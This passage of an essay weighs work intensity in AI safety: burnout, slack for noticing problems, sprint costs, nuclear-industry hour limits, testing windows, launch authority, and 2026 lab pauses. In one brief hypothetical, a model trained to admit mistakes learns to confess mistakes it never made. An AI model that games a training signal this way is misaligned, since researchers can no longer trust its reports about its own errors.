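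Salamon's test of understanding is more useful for deciding how narrowly to focus than how many hours to work. A person can spend 60 hours a week exploring ten ideas, or 35 hours a week on one bad plan. General ability is also hard to measure, so people could excuse almost any hobby by saying it builds that ability. Salamon suggests looking at how they live. People who exercise, study and take an interest in new things are probably building their abilities, while those who say they have no time to read a textbook are probably using them up.

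In the comments, someone objected that a high rate of burnout might be acceptable. Some people are good enough for a safety job if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week, but not if they work 35. If one of them burns out, the field loses a person it would not otherwise have employed.

Salamon agreed that people working 60 hours a week would probably produce more than the same people capped at 35 if only one engineering project mattered and each person's contribution mattered only for a year or two. Even then, she thought holidays and days of rest were worth keeping, because without them she expected many people to work hard on pointless subtasks.

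But she didn't think AI safety was like that. No single project dominated the field, and several were short of managers' time as well as labour. Someone who barely gets a job also adds only the difference between their work and the next candidate's, which may be small. If they stay for two years, they learn how the team works, so a project that wears people out loses that knowledge as well as their hours.

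People can easily misjudge how long an emergency will last, as Salamon did. In 2009 she told herself she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years. She expected to be a negligible part of the AI safety effort after that, so cutting corners seemed fine. Thirteen years later, she thought her part was still not negligible.

### Slack for noticing subtle problems

Salamon also thought that safety research needs people who notice when a project no longer quite makes sense, and she expected people who average 35 hours a week to do this more than people who average 60. One of her reasons came from *Slack gives you space to notice/reflect on subtle things* by Raymond Arnold (Raemon), who works at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

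After his team took on many difficult projects at once one winter, Raemon discussed with the researcher John Wentworth whether this had been wise. In an earlier post, Raemon had budgeted enough slack for three surprise problems a week. Wentworth was more interested in how slack gives people room to notice subtle things and think about them. When urgent problems take up all of someone's attention, they may miss a subtle one without knowing it.

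Raemon thinks slack matters most for problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Someone with enough slack can let their mind wander over a problem like this in the shower. If they have five urgent deadlines, they will probably think about those instead.

Suppose a researcher trains a model to admit its mistakes, and the model then admits twice as many. A busy researcher may record a success and start the next experiment, but one with a free afternoon might read the answers and see that the model also admits to mistakes it never made. It may have learned to apologise a lot, which is much less useful than honesty.

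This account of how discoveries happen is plausible, but Raemon supports it with experience rather than data. Nohria and Gulati's survey found that departments with moderate slack innovated more. That is consistent with Raemon's account, but the survey didn't measure what people noticed.

Shorter hours may not be enough if people fill all their free time. One reader of the post reported having far fewer ideas after starting to listen to audiobooks while travelling. Another pointed out that noticing subtle things takes experience as well as time. A newcomer who can't yet tell which results are strange may gain more from extra hours of study than from a free afternoon.

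### Does trying hard distort people's judgement?

Elias Schmied made a more general case against intensity in *A simple argument for trying less hard*, posted in June 2026. He argues that people who work on AI safety can't be sure whether they are doing good or harm, so they need good judgement about the direction of their work. He says trying hard makes them more prone to motivated reasoning (favouring evidence for what they want to believe) and leaves them less slack for reflection. He concludes that, other things being equal, they should try less hard.

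It is reasonable to worry that some safety work does harm. Schmied notes that a badly written law could make things worse, weak safety research could give people false confidence, and concern about AI safety helped inspire the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He is sceptical of several of the worries he lists, but doesn't think researchers can ignore them. He also quotes Karnofsky, who thinks his own work may be only slightly more than 50% likely to do good, yet still considers AI safety a great cause. But the doubt varies by project, since it is much easier to imagine harm from a political campaign than from fixing a known security fault.

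Doubt about whether the work helps isn't enough to justify working less. Suppose each hour is worth +1 if the work helps and −1 if it harms, and p is the chance that it helps. An hour is then worth 2p − 1 on average. If p is 51%, a 40-hour week is worth 0.8 and a 60-hour week is worth 1.2, so the longer week is still better. Schmied's argument therefore depends on the claim that trying hard makes people worse at choosing what to do, which would lower p.

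If longer hours do lower p, the chance that the work helps, even a small drop may cancel their benefit. When p is 60%, a 40-hour week is worth 8, and a 60-hour week is worth less than that if p falls below about 56.7%. When p starts at 51%, a drop of a third of a percentage point cancels the benefit of the extra 20 hours, but when it starts at 90%, it has to fall to about 76.7%. This fits Schmied's view that his argument applies more to people trying to improve the distant future than to people working on global health, who can see more clearly whether they are helping.

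The claim about distortion is the weakest part of the argument. Schmied cites no study for it. In a footnote, he says only that it is "well-known in psychology" and that the AI model Opus 4.8 wrote the sentence making the claim. He also appeals to active inference, a theory in which beliefs and desires are both expectations about the world, to suggest that wanting anything changes what a person perceives, though he admits that this is more speculative. In practice, people can often tell their desires from their beliefs. A researcher who badly wants an experiment to work still knows that they haven't run it yet.

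People tend to favour conclusions that suit them, but Schmied needs to show that they do this more when they try harder. The sleep experiments give him some support if long hours cut into sleep, because short nights made people worse at combining information and made careful people gather less evidence. The Los Alamos scientists who were too absorbed to think about stopping may be another example. However, trying harder can mean working longer hours or being more committed to a goal. A committed researcher who cuts their week from 60 hours to 40 has more time to reflect, but may be just as attached to their theory. The bias can also favour shorter hours, because someone who wants free weekends has a reason to believe that AI is a long way off.

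A lab could easily test the claim by asking researchers to predict the results of their own experiments, in ordinary weeks and at the end of a sprint, and checking whether they are more overconfident in the sprint. If they aren't, there is little reason to think that trying hard distorts their judgement in the way Schmied fears.

A commenter, Toby, replied that people have no neutral option, because doing nothing also has effects. If a researcher goes home early and the lab releases a model with a fault they would have found, their absence has contributed to the harm. Schmied answered that he doesn't recommend doing nothing, and that the distortion is one consideration among many. That is a fair answer, but it limits what his argument can show, because he says the arguments for trying even harder may outweigh the distortion.

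Toby also suggested that a group might judge well even if its members don't, just as a court can reach a good verdict after hearing two biased lawyers. Schmied doubts this works for the long-term future. A business that misjudges its market may go bankrupt, but nobody gets comparable feedback about their effect on the next century. He also suspects the most influential people tend to be among those who try hardest, so their distorted views would spread furthest. A court can rely on biased lawyers because a judge or jury with no stake in the case makes the decision. A safety organisation lacks that protection if the hardest-working advocates of a plan also decide whether to continue it.

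Another reader thought the advice was sound but badly named, because reflecting on whether a plan makes sense can be a way of trying hard. On this reading, Schmied's advice is aimed at people who push hard in a direction they have already chosen. Someone can work long hours and spend some of them looking for reasons to stop, though Schmied doubts that consciously trying to be objective would fully undo the distortion.

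### What a sprint costs afterwards

Salamon's idea of borrowing from the future is easier to apply with numbers. Suppose a research team sprints for eight weeks and produces 20% more than usual, gaining 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 weeks of ordinary output. Its members are then tired and produce 10% less than usual for the next 26 weeks, losing 26 × 0.1 = 2.6 weeks. Over the 34 weeks, the team produces one week's work less than it would have at its usual pace.

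The sprint can still be the right choice if work done after a certain deadline no longer matters. If that deadline falls at the end of week 8, the team gets the full benefit of the sprint and none of the downside. The table shows that with a later deadline, part or all of the downside arrives before the deadline does.

| Deadline | Weeks of output gained | Weeks of output lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
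| Week 8 | 1.6 | 0 | +1.6 |
| Week 16 | 1.6 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| Week 24 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Week 34 or later | 1.6 | 2.6 | −1.0 |

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how tired people are afterwards. If output fell by 5% instead of 10%, the team would lose only 1.3 weeks, and the sprint would increase total output even without a deadline. The break-even point is a fall of about 6%. The calculation also treats all output as equally good, so it would overstate the value of a sprint in which people made worse decisions.

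People with short timelines don't usually have a definite date in mind. Imagine that a researcher sees a 50% chance of dangerous AI arriving within two years, and thinks it equally likely to arrive in any week of that period. Most people would call this a very short timeline. Yet the sprint is worthwhile only if the AI arrives in the first 24 weeks, and the chance of that is about 12%. On average, the researcher loses about three-quarters of a week's output by sprinting.

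One participant in the 2025 discussion therefore wanted most people to relax more now and work harder as the end approached. But people may not recognise the end until it is too late to do much. Another participant thought effort was worth more now, while people were still forming their views about AI, and would have accepted some later burnout in exchange for getting more done that year. When they tried this, they burned out so quickly that it didn't seem useful even in the short term.

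A vote on a law or the planned launch of a model has a known date, so it is more like the deadline at week 8. A sprint before that date may be worthwhile, provided the work matters less afterwards and the team has time to recover. If another launch follows ten weeks later, the team will start its next sprint still tired from the last one.

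## Should safety teams be exempt from company-wide crunch?

An exemption would let safety staff keep normal hours while the rest of a lab crunched to meet a launch date. No AI lab has publicly adopted one. An exemption makes sense for people who test models and decide whether to release them, but only if the lab also gives them enough days to finish. Researchers looking for new methods need it much less.

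### The case for an exemption

Safety testers' mistakes can be harder to reverse than other employees'. A company can fix a tired engineer's clumsy feature the following week. But if a tired tester doesn't notice that a model can help people build weapons, withdrawing the model later won't take back the instructions people already have. The company has even less control if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that define it), because other people then have their own copies.

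Crunch can also change what testers hope to find. Testers who have given up their weekends for a launch will be disappointed if it slips, so they have a reason to treat an odd result as a glitch. A bonus for approving the accounts by Friday would give auditors a reason to overlook problems, and inviting testers to a launch party before they have tested the model has a similar but weaker effect.

Exempting safety teams from company-wide crunch would do more to keep testers alert than to keep them independent. A tester who goes home at six may still own shares in the company, admire its leaders and believe that a rival would release something worse.

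### Objections and replies

A company needs its testers most during crunch, because the final tests come just before the launch. If the testers go home at six and the launch date doesn't move, they will leave some risks unchecked.

Supporters can answer that overtime hides the effects of delays. Suppose training finishes ten days late and the testers catch up by working at night. The launch goes ahead, managers conclude that the delay did no harm, and next time they count on overtime again. If the testers keep normal hours, managers have to choose openly between fewer tests and a later launch.

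If the safety team is exempt from crunch, managers might well choose to run fewer tests. To prevent this, the lab would need a list of tests that nobody can drop. Otherwise the exemption could backfire, as shorter shifts did in the ROSTERS hospital trial, where each doctor had more patients to look after.

Absent staff also lose influence. During crunch, people settle many questions late in the evening, and an engineer who wants to loosen a safety filter at 10 p.m. will ask whoever is still there. A lab could stagger its testers' shifts so that a rested one is always on duty, and forbid anyone to change a safeguard without that person's agreement. This would work for decisions that people recognise as safety decisions, but the testers would still lose some influence over the casual conversations in which colleagues decide what to build next.

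Separate hours could cause resentment too. Engineers who work 80 hours a week may think that colleagues who work 40 don't care about the mission, and take their warnings less seriously. Airlines largely avoid this problem with pilots. The law limits pilots' hours, so no pilot has to ask for rest as a favour, and other staff can see why pilots need it. A lab could get some of the same benefit by setting its limits long before any crunch and explaining them to everyone.

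Some testers would resent limits on their hours because they believe in the work and want to stay late. That is a good reason to let a researcher stay late exploring an idea, but a weaker reason to let someone stay late checking a model before release, since the volunteers at the shuttle launch site got as tired as anyone else.

Supporters of an exemption have no good answer to the last objection, that a rested safety team still receives rushed work. Exhausted engineers building a model may hand over test software that doesn't work or forget to mention a late change. Rested testers are more likely to notice these problems, and they can send the work back if they have the authority. But they can't check everything, and they will spend part of their testing time fixing other people's mistakes.

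### Why a fully booked team can't absorb surprises

A team on normal hours can still be fully booked. A simple formula from the mathematics of queues shows how much this delays its work:

average time to completion = task time ÷ (1 − load)

A review that takes two days of work is finished after an average of four days, including waiting, if the team is using 50% of its capacity, but after an average of 40 days if it is using 95%.

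A new request has to wait for the reviews already ahead of it. At a load of ρ, there are ρ/(1 − ρ) of these on average. At 80% load, that is four reviews of two days each, so the new request waits an average of eight days before its own two-day review begins.

| Load | Reviews ahead of a new one | Average time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 4 days |
| 80% | 4 | 10 days |
| 90% | 9 | 20 days |
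| 95% | 19 | 40 days |

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that most reviews are short but a few are very long, and that the team does them one at a time, in the order they arrive. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a request and that the load stays constant long enough for the average to settle.

Labs can do better than this with planned work. They know roughly when a model will arrive, and can move urgent reviews to the front of the queue, though this delays the others. If requests still came at random but every review took exactly two days, the average at 95% load would be 21 days instead of 40. If requests also came at regular intervals, nobody would wait. The formula therefore overstates delays for scheduled tests, but it is a reasonable guide for unexpected work.

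It also provides a good argument for overtime. Suppose a team at 95% load works 20% longer hours and stays just as efficient. Its load falls to 79% and each review takes 1.67 days, so the average time to completion drops from 40 days to eight. Most of this gain disappears if managers fill the extra capacity with new work, because the load returns to 95% and the average rises to 33 days.

A safety team exempt from crunch can still fall behind because of everyone else's overtime. If the team is at 80% load and engineers working longer hours send it 15% more changes to review, its load rises to 92% and the average review takes 25 days instead of ten. A lab that exempts its safety team while everyone else crunches may therefore have to launch later, or launch before the reviews are finished.

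### How American nuclear plants limit hours

The closest working precedent is Subpart I of Part 26 of the US nuclear regulations, which limits the hours of workers whose mistakes could endanger a plant. The rule took a long time to arrive. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, recalls in *Managing Nuclear Worker Fatigue* its March 1999 report that workers at one Midwestern plant had logged more than 50,000 hours of overtime in a year. That total may be less alarming than it sounds, because the danger depends on how many of the hours fall on the same few people. Spread evenly across 800 workers, it would be little more than an hour a week each.

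That September Barry Quigley, who worked at a nuclear plant in Illinois, petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to limit working hours. He proposed a maximum of 60 hours a week and 108 hours over two weeks during normal operation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers*. The NRC adopted its rules in March 2008, eight and a half years later.

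According to NRC guidance, the rules apply to people whose duties "directly affect safety and security". These are mainly people who operate or maintain important equipment, direct that work on site or guard the plant, plus some with emergency roles in firefighting, chemistry and radiation protection. eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours*, the online text of the main rule, defines these workers by their duties rather than their job titles.

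An AI lab should apply limits on crunch to the work of running release tests, reviewing their results and approving the launch, whichever team does it. An exemption for "the safety team" would cover a researcher writing a paper on an idea that may never work, but might leave out a product engineer who repairs a safeguard the night before launch.

Nuclear workers with covered duties can work at most 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any seven days. They must get at least ten hours off between shifts in most cases, and a break of at least 34 hours in any nine days. A 72-hour week is as long as a 996 schedule, so the NRC allows a single very long week.

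Further rules stop plants from repeating such weeks indefinitely. They originally required a minimum number of days off. In 2010 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, asked the NRC to replace this requirement with a maximum average of 54 hours a week over a calendar quarter, according to the Federal Register (2011). The NRC kept the days-off requirement but let plants choose a 54-hour weekly average instead, measured over no more than six weeks.

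The length of that period matters a lot. Over a 13-week quarter, someone could work five weeks of 72 hours and eight of 40 and still average about 52. Over six weeks, they could work only two weeks of 72 hours and four of 40, because a third long week would raise the average to 56. A lab that limited its testers' average hours over a whole year would hardly restrict a two-month crunch.

### Outages and waivers

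Nuclear plants face crunch when operators shut a reactor down to refuel or repair it, because the plant earns nothing until it restarts. During the first 60 days of such an outage, the NRC requires fewer days off than usual. Operators can work 12 days out of every 15, or about 67 hours a week on 12-hour shifts.

In January 2026 the NRC let the Palisades plant in Michigan use the looser work-hour limits for outages for up to 60 days while it prepared to reconnect to the grid. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Plant Gets All-Nighter OK* reports that maintenance workers still had to get at least one day off in any seven days. The NRC accepts crunch even in dangerous work, but it sets an end date and protects some rest.

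A plant can also exceed the limits through a waiver, but not simply because it is behind schedule. Under the rule, as reproduced by FindLaw, a manager must normally determine that the waiver is needed to prevent or reduce a safety danger or to keep the site secure. According to the eCFR, a supervisor must then assess the worker face to face no more than four hours before the extra work begins, and the plant must record its reasons. If an AI lab adopted this test, it could ask testers to work through the night to contain a model that was harming people, but not to meet a launch date.

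In March 2026, the NRC added similar requirements for reactors licensed under a new set of rules. The eCFR's *§ 26.202 General provisions for facilities licensed under 10 CFR part 53* requires plants to have a procedure for workers who declare themselves too tired to work safely, and to report each year how often they waived the limits and how they distributed the waivers among workers. Reporting the distribution would be especially useful at a lab, where an average could hide one indispensable tester who worked through every launch.

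Regulators can still relax the limits when staff are scarce. *New Rules for Nuclear Plant Workers*, a Bloomberg article, reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic the NRC allowed six plants to have people work 12-hour days for two weeks, and up to 86 hours a week. In return, the NRC required plants to manage fatigue in other ways. This was a real emergency because an infected crew could have left a plant without enough operators. If a lab declared every launch an emergency, its limits would soon have no effect.

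It is hard to say whether the rules have made plants safer, because the NRC imposed them nationwide, leaving no similar plants to compare against, and serious accidents are too rare to show a trend. NEI complained in 2010 that the rules on days off impeded "many safety-beneficial practices" and made workers' lives worse. NEI had an interest in looser rules, but the complaint is plausible, since a compulsory day off can force a specialist to hand over a half-finished repair. The rules are good evidence that a high-risk industry can limit hours and keep running, but weak evidence that limits prevent accidents.

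Labs would also find limits on working hours harder to apply than nuclear plants do. The plants use fixed shifts and can bring in contractors for outages planned months ahead. AI testers may think about a strange result at home or check an agent's progress on their phones. Few fill in timesheets, so labs would have to start recording hours before they could limit them.

### Five ways to protect testing

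Limiting hours is one of several ways a lab could protect its tests. The measures guard against different problems, and each has its own weakness.

| Measure | What it protects | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on testers' hours | Alertness | Testers rush, or work at home without recording it |
| Reserve staff and rotation | Time for surprises, and rest during long projects | Managers give the reserve other work, or handovers lose information |
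| A testing window that moves with the release date | Days for testing and repairs | Managers call an unfinished model ready, then keep changing it |
| Rest before major decisions | The judgement of those who decide | The decision rests on tests run by tired people |
| Independent authority to hold a launch | The power to act on a warning | Rushed tests produce no warning to act on |

Keeping staff in reserve may be cheaper than it seems. A team of 16 at 95% load would need three more people to reduce its load to 80%. By the queue formula, a review that needs two days of work would then take an average of ten days or less, including the wait, instead of 40. Managers may be tempted to give the three extra people other work because those people will sometimes look idle. The extra staff also have to join well before the launch, so that they know the work when something unexpected happens.

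Requiring rest before a release decision is the easiest measure to adopt. A lab could hold release meetings in the morning and require everyone with a vote to have worked normal hours for the previous two weeks. One free weekend probably isn't enough, judging by the sleep experiments. But if only the executives are rested, they may approve a launch based on a report written by an exhausted tester.

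A moving testing window deals more directly with what went wrong at AI labs. Suppose a lab guarantees 15 days of testing. If training finishes 10 days late, the launch moves back by 10 days. The 15 days should start only when the testers agree that the model is ready to test. If the lab later changes the model in a way that could affect its behaviour, the testers should get extra days to repeat the relevant tests.

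Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its abilities. The government forced these delays, but they suggest that a lab can survive postponing a launch by a few weeks.

The Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act requires signatories to give their evaluation teams adequate resources, including time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies whose models pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the Act by signing the Code. The requirement is closer to a guaranteed testing window than to an exemption from crunch, because a lab could give its testers plenty of days and still expect them to work every evening.

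In California, a lab could make its own promise legally binding. Stelling and colleagues note that state law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own. If a lab wrote a 15-day testing window into its framework, it could be fined for breaking that promise, though it isn't clear what counts as a violation. The fine would also be small. Liu (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* ("Slamming on the brakes, OpenAI suspends frontier model training for two weeks") that OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which is about $1 million every 20 minutes.

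### Who can stop a launch?

More time and rest won't help if nobody can act on what the testers find. The Columbia investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide on any exceptions, judge which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

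Such an authority might have classed the October 2002 foam strike as an anomaly, which the shuttle's managers declined to do. People with no schedule to keep could still have misjudged the foam, but they would have had one less reason to.

An equivalent body at an AI lab would decide whether a test result had crossed one of the lab's danger thresholds, and could hold the launch if it had. It would need its own budget and a way to appeal to the board of directors, because otherwise the chief executive could quietly overrule it or cut its staff.

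Labs' published policies provide little of this. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria, and the median total was 18%. They found it unclear who made the final decision or held a veto, and most companies said only that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. The median score for having a dedicated executive responsible for risk was zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. The researchers scored documents rather than behaviour, so a company may have better safeguards than it describes. Labs may also have improved their frameworks since 2025.

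Independent evaluators embedded in the lab could help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have much the same access as employees. They can see a problem before it reaches a final report, whereas an outside tester with ten days' access may not. But evaluators without the authority to delay a launch still have to persuade someone who has it.

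A movable testing window and an independent authority should probably come before limits on hours. The inquiries into lost spacecraft blamed schedules, thin staffing and ignored warnings more than fatigue. Testers also have less need to work at night once they have enough days and somebody can act on their findings. A limit on hours is still a useful backstop, because people who care deeply about the work may stay late even when nobody asks them to.

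### Slowing the whole company

All of these measures leave the rest of the lab in a hurry. Slowing everyone down would reduce the rushed work that reaches testers, and nobody would resent the safety team for leaving earlier than everyone else. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

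Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, makes an argument much like the case for slack. While people did most AI research, their slowness created "automatic buffers between new model releases", which gave researchers time to explore what each model could do and design better tests. If AI takes over the research, those buffers will disappear, so Hammond wants labs and governments to create artificial ones.

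The signers asked governments for help because a lab that slows down alone may fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Two labs might both prefer to slow down, but each may keep going for fear that the other won't.

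Geoffrey Irving, also quoted by Mowshowitz, rejects the comparison. He thinks the danger is now too great for anyone at a leading lab to rationally keep making models more capable, and that each person or lab that stops makes it easier for others to follow. His argument depends on how dangerous continuing is and how rivals respond, neither of which anyone knows with much confidence. It is also less convincing for rivals abroad. Axios reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

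### OpenAI's partial pause

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a voluntary two-week pause in some reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the newest models it planned to release. The decision followed the Hugging Face incident and signs that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

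The pause in training probably did little to ease the pressure of the next launch. Liu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect only later ones. OpenAI released Astra in September. A pause in training relieves testers mostly in later months, when the delayed models would have reached them.

It may have created more work for safety staff in the meantime. Liu writes that OpenAI built a new monitoring system that is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. An alert at 3 a.m. is useful only if someone on duty is awake enough to deal with it. OpenAI therefore needs enough people on its rota, as a hospital or a nuclear plant does, or the same few people will lose sleep.

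Liu reports that some readers of OpenAI's announcement doubted its explanation. They asked how outsiders could verify that the company had strengthened its safeguards, and whether labs would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. These doubts are reasonable, though they aren't evidence that OpenAI did this. The company could address them by letting independent evaluators see why it stopped and what it required before it resumed. The question soon came up again when OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026).

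### A wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants the law to require slower development. His November essay outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, outside tests and a government power to block dangerous training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the legislation would also make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

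Suppose a lab needs 100 days to build a model and can't begin until the previous one is available to help. It would build about 3.7 models a year with no wait, but only 1.9 if each new model became available after a 90-day wait. If AI cut the building time to 25 days, the same wait would have a much bigger effect, reducing the number from nearly 15 a year to about three. The real effect would be smaller if the lab could make progress with older models while it waited.

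The wait would guarantee researchers time to study a new model before the lab used it to develop the next one. Because the wait would restrict only the lab's use of the model in its own research, it wouldn't guarantee time for testing before release. Unless another rule prevented it, a company could still rush the model to customers in the first week.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argued that the rules would create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that would be unworkable for the many small, specialised models businesses use. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter.

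Sacks's objection is strong against audits that cost every company the same amount. A wait could also badly hurt a small company, since 90 days is a third of the time a startup with nine months of cash has left. But Amodei's proposed wait targets a few very powerful models that help build their successors. If Congress drafted the law to cover only those, most of the small models Sacks wants to protect would be exempt. It is reasonable to worry that Congress would draft it more broadly.

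Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a different problem with Amodei's earlier call, in September, for a slowdown. He agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Anthropic's lead doesn't make the proposal wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone other than the labs decide how long the slowdown lasts.

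Congress had passed no such law by early December, so for now labs set their own limits. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training its most advanced models before using them in research to improve future ones. It has also paused releases of new frontier models to the general public until it improves the software that detects misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. The transfers should eventually give the safety teams more capacity, but existing members will have to train the newcomers first.

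Anthropic also delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, though other news may have caused the rise.

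A delay like this can still produce its own crunch. If safety staff have to finish a long list of improvements by January, they may work as late as they would before a launch. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then. That promise may help safety staff more than the six weeks themselves, provided they have a say in whether the company is satisfied.
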